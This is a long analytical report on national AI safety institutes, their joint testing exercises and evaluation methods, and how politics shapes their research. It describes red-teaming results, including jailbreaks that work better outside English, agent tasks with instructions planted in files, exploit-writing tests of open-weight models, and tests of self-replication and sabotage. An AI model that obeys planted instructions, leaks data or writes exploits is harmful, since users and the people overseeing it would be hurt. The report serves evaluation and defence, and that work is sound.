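In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) set out its plans for the country's institute in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*. The office concluded that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and so had produced only guides for companies. The institute had paid NEC and other firms to develop an automatic testing tool, which it released under its own name, and had passed on datasets made by the National Institute of Informatics in the same way. Much of the skill stays with contractors when their contracts end.

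The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of people and money, and the government has promised more of both. A supplementary budget gave the institute ¥380 million in the 2024 financial year, and the next year's provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it (roughly £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a staff of 200, to match the UK, but the official roadmap plans for 60 people in about a year and 100 in about three.

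Money may not fix the problem the Cabinet Office described. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a January plan for some of the new work, the economy ministry (経済産業省) expects companies to make the datasets and evaluation software under contract. The ruling party had also asked the government to let the institute pay experts more than civil servants earn, which might do more for its in-house skill than more contracts would.

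### Japan's test of GLM-5.3

The institute published its first comparison of models' ability to write exploits on 2 October 2026. From its tests of GLM-5.2, the institute concluded that open-weight models had only a limited ability to write advanced exploits. On 30 October it published a second assessment, of GLM-5.3, which CAISI had already tested. Both assessments used ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

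In the first run of the second assessment, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. According to 日本時事新聞, staff checked the records and found that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could have written a working exploit in those tasks and still scored nothing.

The staff then changed three settings in the program that ran the test. They sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, kept the reasoning it returned in its working context, and explicitly switched on its reasoning mode.

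| Model | Average before the changes | Average after the changes | Tasks at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | Not retested | 1 of 41 |

GLM-5.3's score rose nearly fourteenfold, while GLM-5.2's rose by a fifth. The staff changed all three settings at once, so they can't tell which one mattered. They also retested only the two GLM models, so the table is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better at this than Opus 4.8. The comparison between the two GLM models is stronger evidence, because both ran under the new settings.

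At the highest level, a model controls which instruction the program runs next or achieves arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks. But the institute tested the JavaScript engine on its own, without the protections of a real browser, and the model may have seen published exploits for some of these old flaws during training.

The institute also used the results to advise defenders. Companies usually have more software flaws than they can fix at once, so they prioritize by how severe each flaw is and whether attackers already exploit it. The institute suggested also considering whether an open-weight model has managed to exploit the flaw. It calls this idea AI-MEVIS and hasn't yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

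Japan is still doing a lot of work on its own language and industries. Eight groups are building tests for a benchmark project called JAI-Trust, covering subjects including bias, misinformation, jailbreaks, data leaks and agents. In October, the institute also updated its plans for work with industry, naming healthcare, robotics, education and geographic AI as priorities, according to 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026). NICT, a partner that specialises in communications research, is developing a platform that keeps testing AI systems automatically with borderline questions. It hopes to have this running in the next financial year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

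### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute instead of setting up a new agency. It had founded the centre two years earlier with S$50 million from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital agency. That money was for work on trust technologies in general, so it is not a budget for AI safety. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists four interests for the institute: testing, safe model design, checking the origin and reliability of content, and governance.

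Singapore AISI's most distinctive work is on languages. In a 2026 red-teaming challenge, people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak private data, in English and in regional languages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the institute, reports inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. For example, an app might refuse to reveal a customer's address in English but reveal it when asked in Malay.

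A challenge of this kind is useful for finding failures because native speakers try phrasings that a researcher in London or San Francisco might not think of. Participants choose their own attacks and stop when they succeed, so the results are a weaker guide to how common the failures are. To measure that, the institute would need to put the same requests to each app in every language. The institute has done more controlled work in the joint tests it led for the International Network, and with Korea it has tested whether agents leak data during routine office work.

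The *Singapore Consensus* sets out research priorities that experts from many countries support. It contains no new experiments, but a small country can probably influence more research by helping to set the agenda than by funding another laboratory.

Several well-known Singaporean testing tools don't belong to the institute. Project Moonshot, open-source software for benchmarking and red-teaming language models, comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by IMDA. The foundation and IMDA also ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025, which paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists AI Verify, an older toolkit for checking how well an organisation governs its AI, separately from the institute. IMDA is involved in all of this work, so the country's output is larger than the institute's. A company in Singapore that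 wants its chatbot tested would probably go to the foundation. The institute is the likelier contact for a foreign government that wants to compare test methods.

### Korea

Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. Unusually, it also has a basis in law. According to the OECD, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute. The law gives it tasks such as analysing risks and researching ways to evaluate AI systems. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*, the risks it studies include models that help with chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Its remit is therefore close to those of UK AISI and CAISI.

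Korea's institute has done more testing than its public record suggests. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for hacking, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). All 42 were already on the market. Korea had no legal or institutional channel for giving the institute models before release, and the science ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one. The Act therefore gives the institute a secure place in government but not the early access to models that UK AISI has by voluntary agreement.

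The institute published its first results in December 2025, for Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. It used its own evaluation tools, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. The ministry later told Money Today that very few governments had published evaluations of commercial models, and that the UK had done so only twice, both times with the US. The claim about the UK was wrong by then, because UK AISI had published its own results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring. The ministry's point is fair for Japan, Singapore, Canada and France, but an institute that has tested 42 models could publish much more.

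ETRI also does its own safety research, some of which is easy to mistake for the institute's. One example is HoliSafe-Bench, which tests models that read both images and text, including on cases where the picture and the question are each harmless but the combination is dangerous. ETRI credits other national research programmes with funding this work. Its researchers also spent more than five years on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard for testing AI systems. The institute should benefit from being in the same organisation as these researchers, though it is hard to say how much.

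In March 2026 the institute also released an official Korean translation of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, in which scientists from many countries survey the research, and added examples of Korean law and technology. Officials who apply the AI Basic Act need agreed Korean terms for what they regulate, so the translation is useful even though it is not new research.

### Canada

Canada's institute, led by the federal industry department, has two parts. The National Research Council runs a programme on subjects the government chooses, such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR, an independent research organisation, received C$27 million of the C$50 million the government had earlier announced for AI safety, to fund researchers elsewhere.

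CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten projects received C$100,000 each, and two received C$700,000 each.

The small grants cover a wide range of topics. Yoshua Bengio leads a project on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to CKPGToday's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Another project, CIPHER, is building a system to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, in which people check what the AI finds. CIFAR's programme has also supported work on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots. Davidson highlights how the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, compared the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

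The two larger grants fund work on narrower problems, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. One research network works on AI systems that treat speakers of some dialects worse than others. The other aims to protect courts from AI-generated content, such as fake recordings submitted as evidence. A lab testing models for bioweapons risk would be unlikely to study either problem. CIFAR's programme deliberately started with known and emerging risks rather than AI's possible threat to humanity's survival, as Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

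It has since moved somewhat closer to the second subject. In February 2026 CIFAR committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects in UK AISI's Alignment Project. Each can receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This costs Canada less than running its own competition, and its researchers join a larger group working on the same problems.

The National Research Council's half is much less visible to the public. Canada has taken part in the International Network's joint tests, but the government may well keep most of its security work private. Outsiders therefore know the institute mainly through research it funded but did not carry out. These grants are small for the field. One hundred thousand Canadian dollars supports one or two junior researchers for a year, while a frontier evaluation team needs several people who stay long enough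 to learn from their mistakes.

### France

INESIA, the French institute, brings together four existing bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators; and LNE, the national measurement laboratory. The government launched it on 31 January 2025 without creating a new legal entity, and two government offices coordinate its work. Its programme covers systemic risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and tests of models' performance and reliability.

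The arrangement gave France experienced testers from the first day. LNE reports that it has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots (LNE, 2025). But nearly all of that experience predates INESIA, and LNE would presumably have kept testing without it.

Deciding what counts as INESIA's published work is equally hard. A few days after the launch, during the international AI summit, ANSSI ran an exercise at a Paris cybersecurity centre on how organisations would handle cyber threats to AI systems. In its review, ANSSI (2025) described strong cooperation between AI and security specialists and counted 57 press articles. An exercise like this can show whether people know whom to call in a crisis, but it doesn't measure what any model can do. Press coverage is a poor measure of whether the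 participants are better prepared.

French researchers have also joined the International Network's joint tests, and Inria publishes a great deal of AI research under its own name, but INESIA's separate contribution is still small by comparison. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) called INESIA a first in Europe and described it as a way to build trust in AI. The UK had opened its institute more than a year earlier, so the claim can be true only of the European Union.

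### Form, money or access

Japan's Cabinet Office sorted the institutes into three groups while planning its own reforms. It described the UK and US governments as building their own testing ability, and the EU, including France, as relying on law and market rules. It described Singapore, Canada and Korea as relying on open-source work and the research community. Korea fits poorly in the last group because its institute had evaluated dozens of models itself. It is simpler to compare the institutes by who does the work.

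| Country | Form | Who does most of the work | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Office inside a technology agency | Its own staff, contractors and partner laboratories | Guides, tools and, since October 2026, cyber tests |
| Singapore | University centre that works with the digital agency | University researchers and invited participants | Multilingual tests and research priorities |
| Korea | Unit of a state laboratory | Its own researchers | Tests of released models, mostly unpublished |
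| Canada | Government programme plus a research fund | University researchers with grants | Academic research on many subjects |
| France | Federation of four public bodies | Staff of the four bodies | Mostly the members' own work |

How an institute was organised explains quite well what kind of work it produced. Canada gave more than half its money to a research funder, and the result was research projects. France left its experts in their existing organisations, where they continued their own programmes. Korea put researchers in a laboratory to evaluate models, and they produced evaluations.

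An institute can do a lot of useful testing without special access to companies' models. Japan signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, but the model that was best at writing exploits in its published tests is a Chinese one that anyone can download. Korea evaluated 42 models without early access to any of them. Without access, though, an institute can't warn its government about a model before release, and it may have to test a closed model with the safeguards on.

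Money matters mainly because it pays for people. Japan's GLM-5.3 run took about 74 hours and an estimated $679 in model fees, so a test ten times larger would still be cheap by government standards. Japan's cyber tests followed a large increase in its institute's budget, which fits the Cabinet Office's diagnosis. But they also followed an instruction from the prime minister and a very critical review, either of which could have changed the institute's priorities without extra money. An institute can also have a respectable budget, such as Canada's C$27 million, and still not build a testing team if the government gives the money to somebody else.

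### Whether smaller institutes should specialise

One argument for specialising is that the big institutes miss some harms. Most safety tests are in English and reflect American or British life, and translating them isn't enough because some harms depend on local customs or disputes. KT, a Korean telecoms company, built a benchmark with Korea University that covers two topics a tester in London would be unlikely to think of: fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent, and the territorial dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands (Kim (2026), in *KT Unveils AI Safety Benchmark Reflecting Korean Culture*). CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese government talking points far more often in Chinese than in English, which is further evidence that a test in one language can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in another.

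Local law and particular industries offer similar opportunities. A Canadian court has to assess possibly fake evidence under Canadian rules, and a Japanese robot maker needs tests that suit its factories. A second or third government test of the same model's hacking ability adds less, because an exploit for Chrome works the same way in Tokyo and Toronto.

KT's benchmark is also a reason to doubt that governments need to write such tests themselves. If a telecoms company and a university can write good tests of Korean social issues, the institute might do better to check and share them. Governments have a clearer advantage in testing whether models can help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, because they can use classified knowledge.

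Copying UK AISI in full would still be risky, because a country could build a large team around early access and then have to pay its staff while they waited for models. Japan's ruling party wanted foreign developers to commission Japan's institute to test frontier models before release, but the developers and the American government would have to agree. Even Britain's access looked uncertain in October 2026, when reports said that the White House had restricted it. The British AI minister then confirmed that the country would keep its access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

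Most of these countries would probably do best to specialise while keeping a small team that can test open-weight models. Such a team gives a government some way to check what other governments and companies report. When the US tests a Chinese model, for instance, a similar result from Japan is more persuasive than a second American one. Japan's average for GLM-5.3 was close to the 8.7 points that Z.ai reported, even though Japan and Z.ai had very different interests in the result.

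A small team also learns to notice when a test has gone wrong. Japan AISI's staff could easily have published the 0.61 result and told companies that GLM-5.3 was harmless, but they had reason to be suspicious because others had already reported that it was good at hacking. A team testing an unreleased model might have no such warning, so it makes sense to practise on models that other people have also tested.

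## Joint testing by several governments

Two competent laboratories can give the same model the same test and report different scores. The difference can come from elicitation, from how the questions are translated, or from how strict the graders are. Japan AISI got two very different scores for GLM-5.3 depending on the set-up. A government that wants to rely on another's results needs to know how much these choices can change a score, and joint tests are a way to measure that.

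The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network, in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST. Its members have published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Who ran models | Models | Main tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Public tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 14 |
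| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia; the UK led a separate cyber part | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 10 |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, Korea | Mainly four unnamed models, two for each part | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks, 119 hacking tasks | 9 for fraud and leaks |

### The pilot

The three institutes that ran the pilot deliberately chose old, easy tests so they could focus on learning to work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's testing, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The teams shared their code, read the logs together and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of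 extracting the final answer from the model's text. After they fixed these problems, the score in Singapore's testing rose to 96.2%, so about three in five of the model's apparent mistakes there had come from the test set-up.

The institutes could not settle the other disagreement by debugging. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions. All three scores are valid, but the American one is closer to what a careful user could get from the model, and the British one to what it does with basic instructions. The institutes concluded that testers should report a range of results across different prompting strategies.

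The US also ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages and found that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Safety in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues give a fuller account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Singapore ran both models in every language, and the institutes' own speakers of each language and an AI judge graded the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

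The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of it. Jailbreaks worked best, especially outside English. On privacy, though, the English score was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In Japanese, the judge's disagreement with the human graders was larger than the safety gap the exercise was meant to measure, so a test graded only by AI could have hidden that gap or shown one that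 did not exist.

Translation caused problems that no judge could fix. Canada's graders, who assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for piracy, because Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired at the start of 2016.

### Fraud, leaks and hacking by agents

The network published the third exercise alongside its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. The US did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two agents worked with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but included a trap, such as instructions planted in a file or a password among tweets the agent had to post.

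One agent passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%. These rates are lower than those in the multilingual exercise, but they don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. The weaker agent leaked less in Farsi than in English, and Canada's team thought this was because it was worse at following the attacker's Farsi instructions. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

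Two AI judges graded the agents' work alongside people. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

Such leniency can inflate a published result. Suppose people pass 40% of an agent's tasks and a judge disagrees with them on 30% of all tasks. If three quarters of the disagreements are cases where the judge passes work that people fail, the judge adds 22.5 points and removes 7.5, and reports a pass rate of 55%. Some of the disagreement isn't the judge's fault, because human graders also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

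The UK led the hacking tests, working with Australia and the European Commission's AI Office. They tested two open-weight models, called E and F, giving each ten attempts at each task and changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode, the easier benchmark, and 10.5% on Cybench. Small changes to the prompts had no significant effect. Removing a single tool didn't either, because the agents found other ways to do the same work, such as running Python from the command line when they had no Python tool. But this used far more tokens, so a laboratory with a tight token limit might have recorded a much larger drop in success rate.

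Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes. That result is now a poor guide for newer models, which UK AISI later found were still improving at 50 million tokens on its own hacking tasks. Seah and colleagues' more durable advice is to find the point at which a comparable model stops improving, then set the limit beyond it.

The testers also found faults in the tasks. One Intercode prompt sent agents to a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

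### How one setting can change a success rate

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, had a clear effect on Model E. Suppose a model has two options at some point in an attack, and at a temperature of 1 it picks the right one with probability *p*. At temperature *T* the probability becomes

*p*(*T*) = *p*^(1/*T*) / ( *p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*) )

Lowering the temperature below 1 makes the model pick the likelier option more often, and raising it above 1 has the opposite effect. The next table is based on a hypothetical attack with 20 such choices, in which *p* is 98% and a single wrong choice makes the attempt fail.

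| Temperature | Right choice at one step | All 20 choices right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 99.6% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 98.0% | 67% |
| 1.15 | 96.7% | 51% |

One laboratory could honestly report that this model nearly always succeeds, and another that it succeeds half the time. The difference is usually smaller with real agents because they can often recover from a mistake. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the number of different commands it tried more than doubled.

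Model F's success rate hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect this was because its settings removed unlikely options before the model chose. Model F kept only the likeliest options that together made up 95% of the probability. In the invented attack, that rule would remove the wrong option at every temperature in the table, and the model would always succeed. Two laboratories that agree on a temperature can therefore still get different results if they don't also agree on this cut-off. (The list of key findings at the end of the report swaps the two models and says that F declined.)

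Korea varied the temperature between 0 and 1 in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant difference. Testers can't assume that an effect found with one model and task applies to another, so the participants recommended trying several settings on a few tasks before a full run.

### Who ran the tests

A few institutes controlled most of the work in these exercises, although the network describes them as joint. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each member's role, based on the published reports. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. The reports don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

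Kenya's role grew over time. It graded and analysed Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise, and for the agent tests it also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the grading guides. Adan and colleagues argue that members in this position contribute without gaining the ability to test a model on their own terms. They also point out that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the errors had the least control over the judges.

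The evidence for a lack of control is weaker than the evidence for the division of work. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, Canada and perhaps Kenya may have chosen to specialise, and official reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Running every test in one place also makes languages easier to compare. If Kenya had tested Kiswahili on its own machines, a low score might have been due to the machines rather than the language.

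The exercises seem to have trained staff who then stayed with the work. Of the 46 contributors named in the multilingual report, 33 are also named in the report on agents, including all four Kenyans and all seven Koreans. Participants learned to translate tools as well as questions, read agents' logs and argue over borderline grades, skills an institute needs before it can test anything dangerous.

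The exercises produced much less knowledge about frontier risk. The institutes used mostly public tests, and often models that were well behind the frontier. They ran the language tests once per model and did not identify the models behind individual scores. They also said that the results were not the main purpose. A minister worried about a new model would have learned more from the tests that the UK and US ran together before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

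### The network's agreed practices

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego, where they confirmed its change of name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the present one. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The UK became the network's coordinator.

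Two months later the members published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, they agreed that testers should decide before they start what they want to find out, report their uncertainty, and give enough detail for others to repeat the work. These points are sensible but general. The members left five questions open, including how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities, what to prioritise when money is short, and how to test a complete AI product instead of just the model.

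The first detailed guidance came in July 2026, when the network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) addresses the pilot's problem of different prompts. It says testers should always grade answers in the same way, but may prompt each model differently if they want to know the best it can do. It also recommends checking AI judges against human grades on a representative sample of answers.

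NAAIMES recommends that testers divide their questions into three groups: two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The American and British institutes had already kept practice tasks separate when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. A test with 200 questions would have about 50 left for the final score, and at a 70% success rate the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for all 200. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says large tests can use a smaller share for tuning.

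The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of models' capabilities, and leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and trials with people. Those methods matter most for frontier risk, but members agree less about them. After Seoul, members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some members have also published their own answers to the open questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues for sharing as much as possible while withholding details such as dangerous test questions and working jailbreaks.

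### Smaller tests in 2026 and the British offer

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by the whole network by October 2026. Members have worked in pairs instead. The UK and US assessed Kimi K3 together in July. Singapore and Korea followed up the 2025 agent tests' finding that agents can mishandle private data even when nobody is attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they gave agents 12 routine jobs, such as preparing for a new employee, and looked for five kinds of leak. Two institutes can agree on a design much faster than ten, but their test covers fewer languages and shows less about how much results vary between laboratories.

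On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham said he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office did not say which countries or on what terms. It said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The UK can lend staff and explain its methods, and anyone can already download much of its software. It probably can't share unreleased models without their developers' permission, and the American government might object too. A country with a small institute could still gain a lot by running tests of open-weight models itself, with British staff helping to find the faults. Adan and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for future joint exercises, with every participant having direct access to the models and leading at least one part of the work.

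## How ministers and political mandates change the research agenda

Ministers influence what the institutes study in several ways. For example, when Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, he committed its researchers to work they may not have chosen. The British and American governments also renamed their institutes in 2025, but the research changed less than the new names suggested.

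### How ministers influence the work

A government first limits an institute's research agenda through the mandate it sets at founding. In 2023 the UK government told UK AISI to study advanced AI and not to regulate it. This mandate is largely why the institute tests general-purpose models from a few companies and not, for example, the software a council might use to detect benefit fraud.

Ministers can later change the institute's priorities without a vote in Parliament. In 2025, the technology secretary at the time renamed the institute and gave it a new team on criminal misuse with only a short written statement (Kyle, 2025).

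Governments also influence research through funding, though less precisely. The October 2026 Budget increased UK AISI's funding, but in early 2025 the American institute was unsure how much of its own it would keep. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, it narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and the administration also proposed to shrink NIST's budget. An institute that fears for its funding has an obvious reason to study whatever the new administration cares about.

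Appointments can also affect the research agenda. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as UK AISI's chief technology officer. In a tribute published by the Cabinet Office, Narayan credited her with setting up AI Growth Zones across the country and securing an AI deal with Ukraine. She therefore helped both to promote the AI industry and to direct research on its dangers. Her dual role probably gave the researchers quick access to the prime minister, but it also made it easier for his office to influence their research.

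Ministers also ask for work at short notice. The Prime Minister's Office left UK AISI only about two weeks to publish its details of international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Such a request takes staff time away from testing models and pushes UK AISI towards standards work, which has mostly been NIST's job.

### From Safety to Security in Britain

Kyle said the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on". He said its work covered the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. The criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

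The UK government's 2023 paper founding the AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects that the institute's evaluations would investigate. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that the government had taken "AI safety" to mean preventing both accidental and deliberate harm. A recruitment tool that marks down women does accidental harm, with no attacker involved, so it fits the institute's original name but not its new one, the AI Security Institute.

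British politicians were asking for this change before Kyle's list appeared. About a year before the renaming, a House of Lords committee had called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated and asked for more attention to near-term security risks such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The renaming came a few weeks after Trump returned to office, and a wish to please Washington may have affected the timing.

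The next table compares the institute's work before and after February 2025.

| Topic | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Short tasks, including in the tests of Sonnet and o1 | Simulated company networks, trend estimates, studies of open-weight models |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions written by experts | Longer written tasks, laboratory trials with novices |
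| Safeguards | Jailbreak tests, published from May 2024 | Months of attacks on OpenAI's defences, filtering of training data |
| Loss of control and alignment | Work on safety cases from August 2024 | Tests of self-replication and sabotage, £27 million for outside research |
| Persuasion and emotional reliance | Experiments under way from December 2024 | Studies of persuasion, petitions and companionship |
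| Crime | No dedicated team | Criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Named in the founding paper | Outside the remit |

The table lists subjects but not how much effort went into each. Publication counts wouldn't measure effort well either, because the institute keeps much of its security work private.

Bias is the only subject in the table that the government removed. Kyle said his department dealt with it elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition. Seventeen months later Burnham broke up that department. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published that September, describes AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and warns that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. UK AISI would be an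 odd choice to inspect a prison's software, but it is well placed to test whether a frontier model gives worse advice to people with certain names. The government has told it that such questions are not its job.

Kyle explicitly kept loss of control in the remit. He cited the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute's work on this subject has since grown, which suggests that the word "security" did not narrow its agenda to hackers and terrorists. Persuasion research also continued, although it touches on free speech. Kyle had left some room for it when he spoke of defending the country's "democratic way of life".

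### The American reforms

The language changed more dramatically in the United States. In May 2025, officials planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An Axios source who had seen an early draft of the announcement said it gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. By June, officials had dropped "safety" from the name. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

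FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the centre's main role was largely unchanged. Lutnick complained about regulation, but the institute had never had regulatory power.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and gave CAISI more specific tasks: evaluating Chinese models, working with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, and recruiting leading researchers. The plan also included a programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack, work that many researchers would call AI safety. The plan was much more political on social harms. Under it, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework, and CAISI was to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking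 points.

CAISI has therefore measured political bias in models, but only bias towards the Chinese government. The Action Plan is a clear political cause of this change of subject. It is harder to argue that the administration removed work on bias from the institute's agenda. The institute's main draft guidance under President Biden, AI 800-1, already dealt only with deliberate misuse. In its 2024 tests of Sonnet and o1, the institute concentrated on biology, hacking and software, much as Trump's officials would have wanted.

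The renaming of AI to "super intelligence" in autumn 2026 has had little visible effect on research. NIST's later documents cover the same subjects as before, such as uplift and incidents. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The main drawback is that the new name confuses people who search for research on "superintelligence" in the older sense.

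### Politics or better models

Ministers asked for more hacking research and the institutes produced more of it, but models also became much better at hacking over the same period. UK AISI built Zero Energy after models had finished its earlier simulated network, and it would have needed a harder test whatever the institute was called. The growth of hacking research therefore doesn't by itself show that politicians replaced safety with security and the researchers did as they were told.

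One way to separate the causes is to compare an institute with testers that have no minister. Let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be the share of the institute's staff time that goes to hacking before and after the political change, and *O*₁ and *O*₂ the same shares at similar organisations outside government. Then

effect of politics ≈ (*I*₂ − *I*₁) − (*O*₂ − *O*₁)

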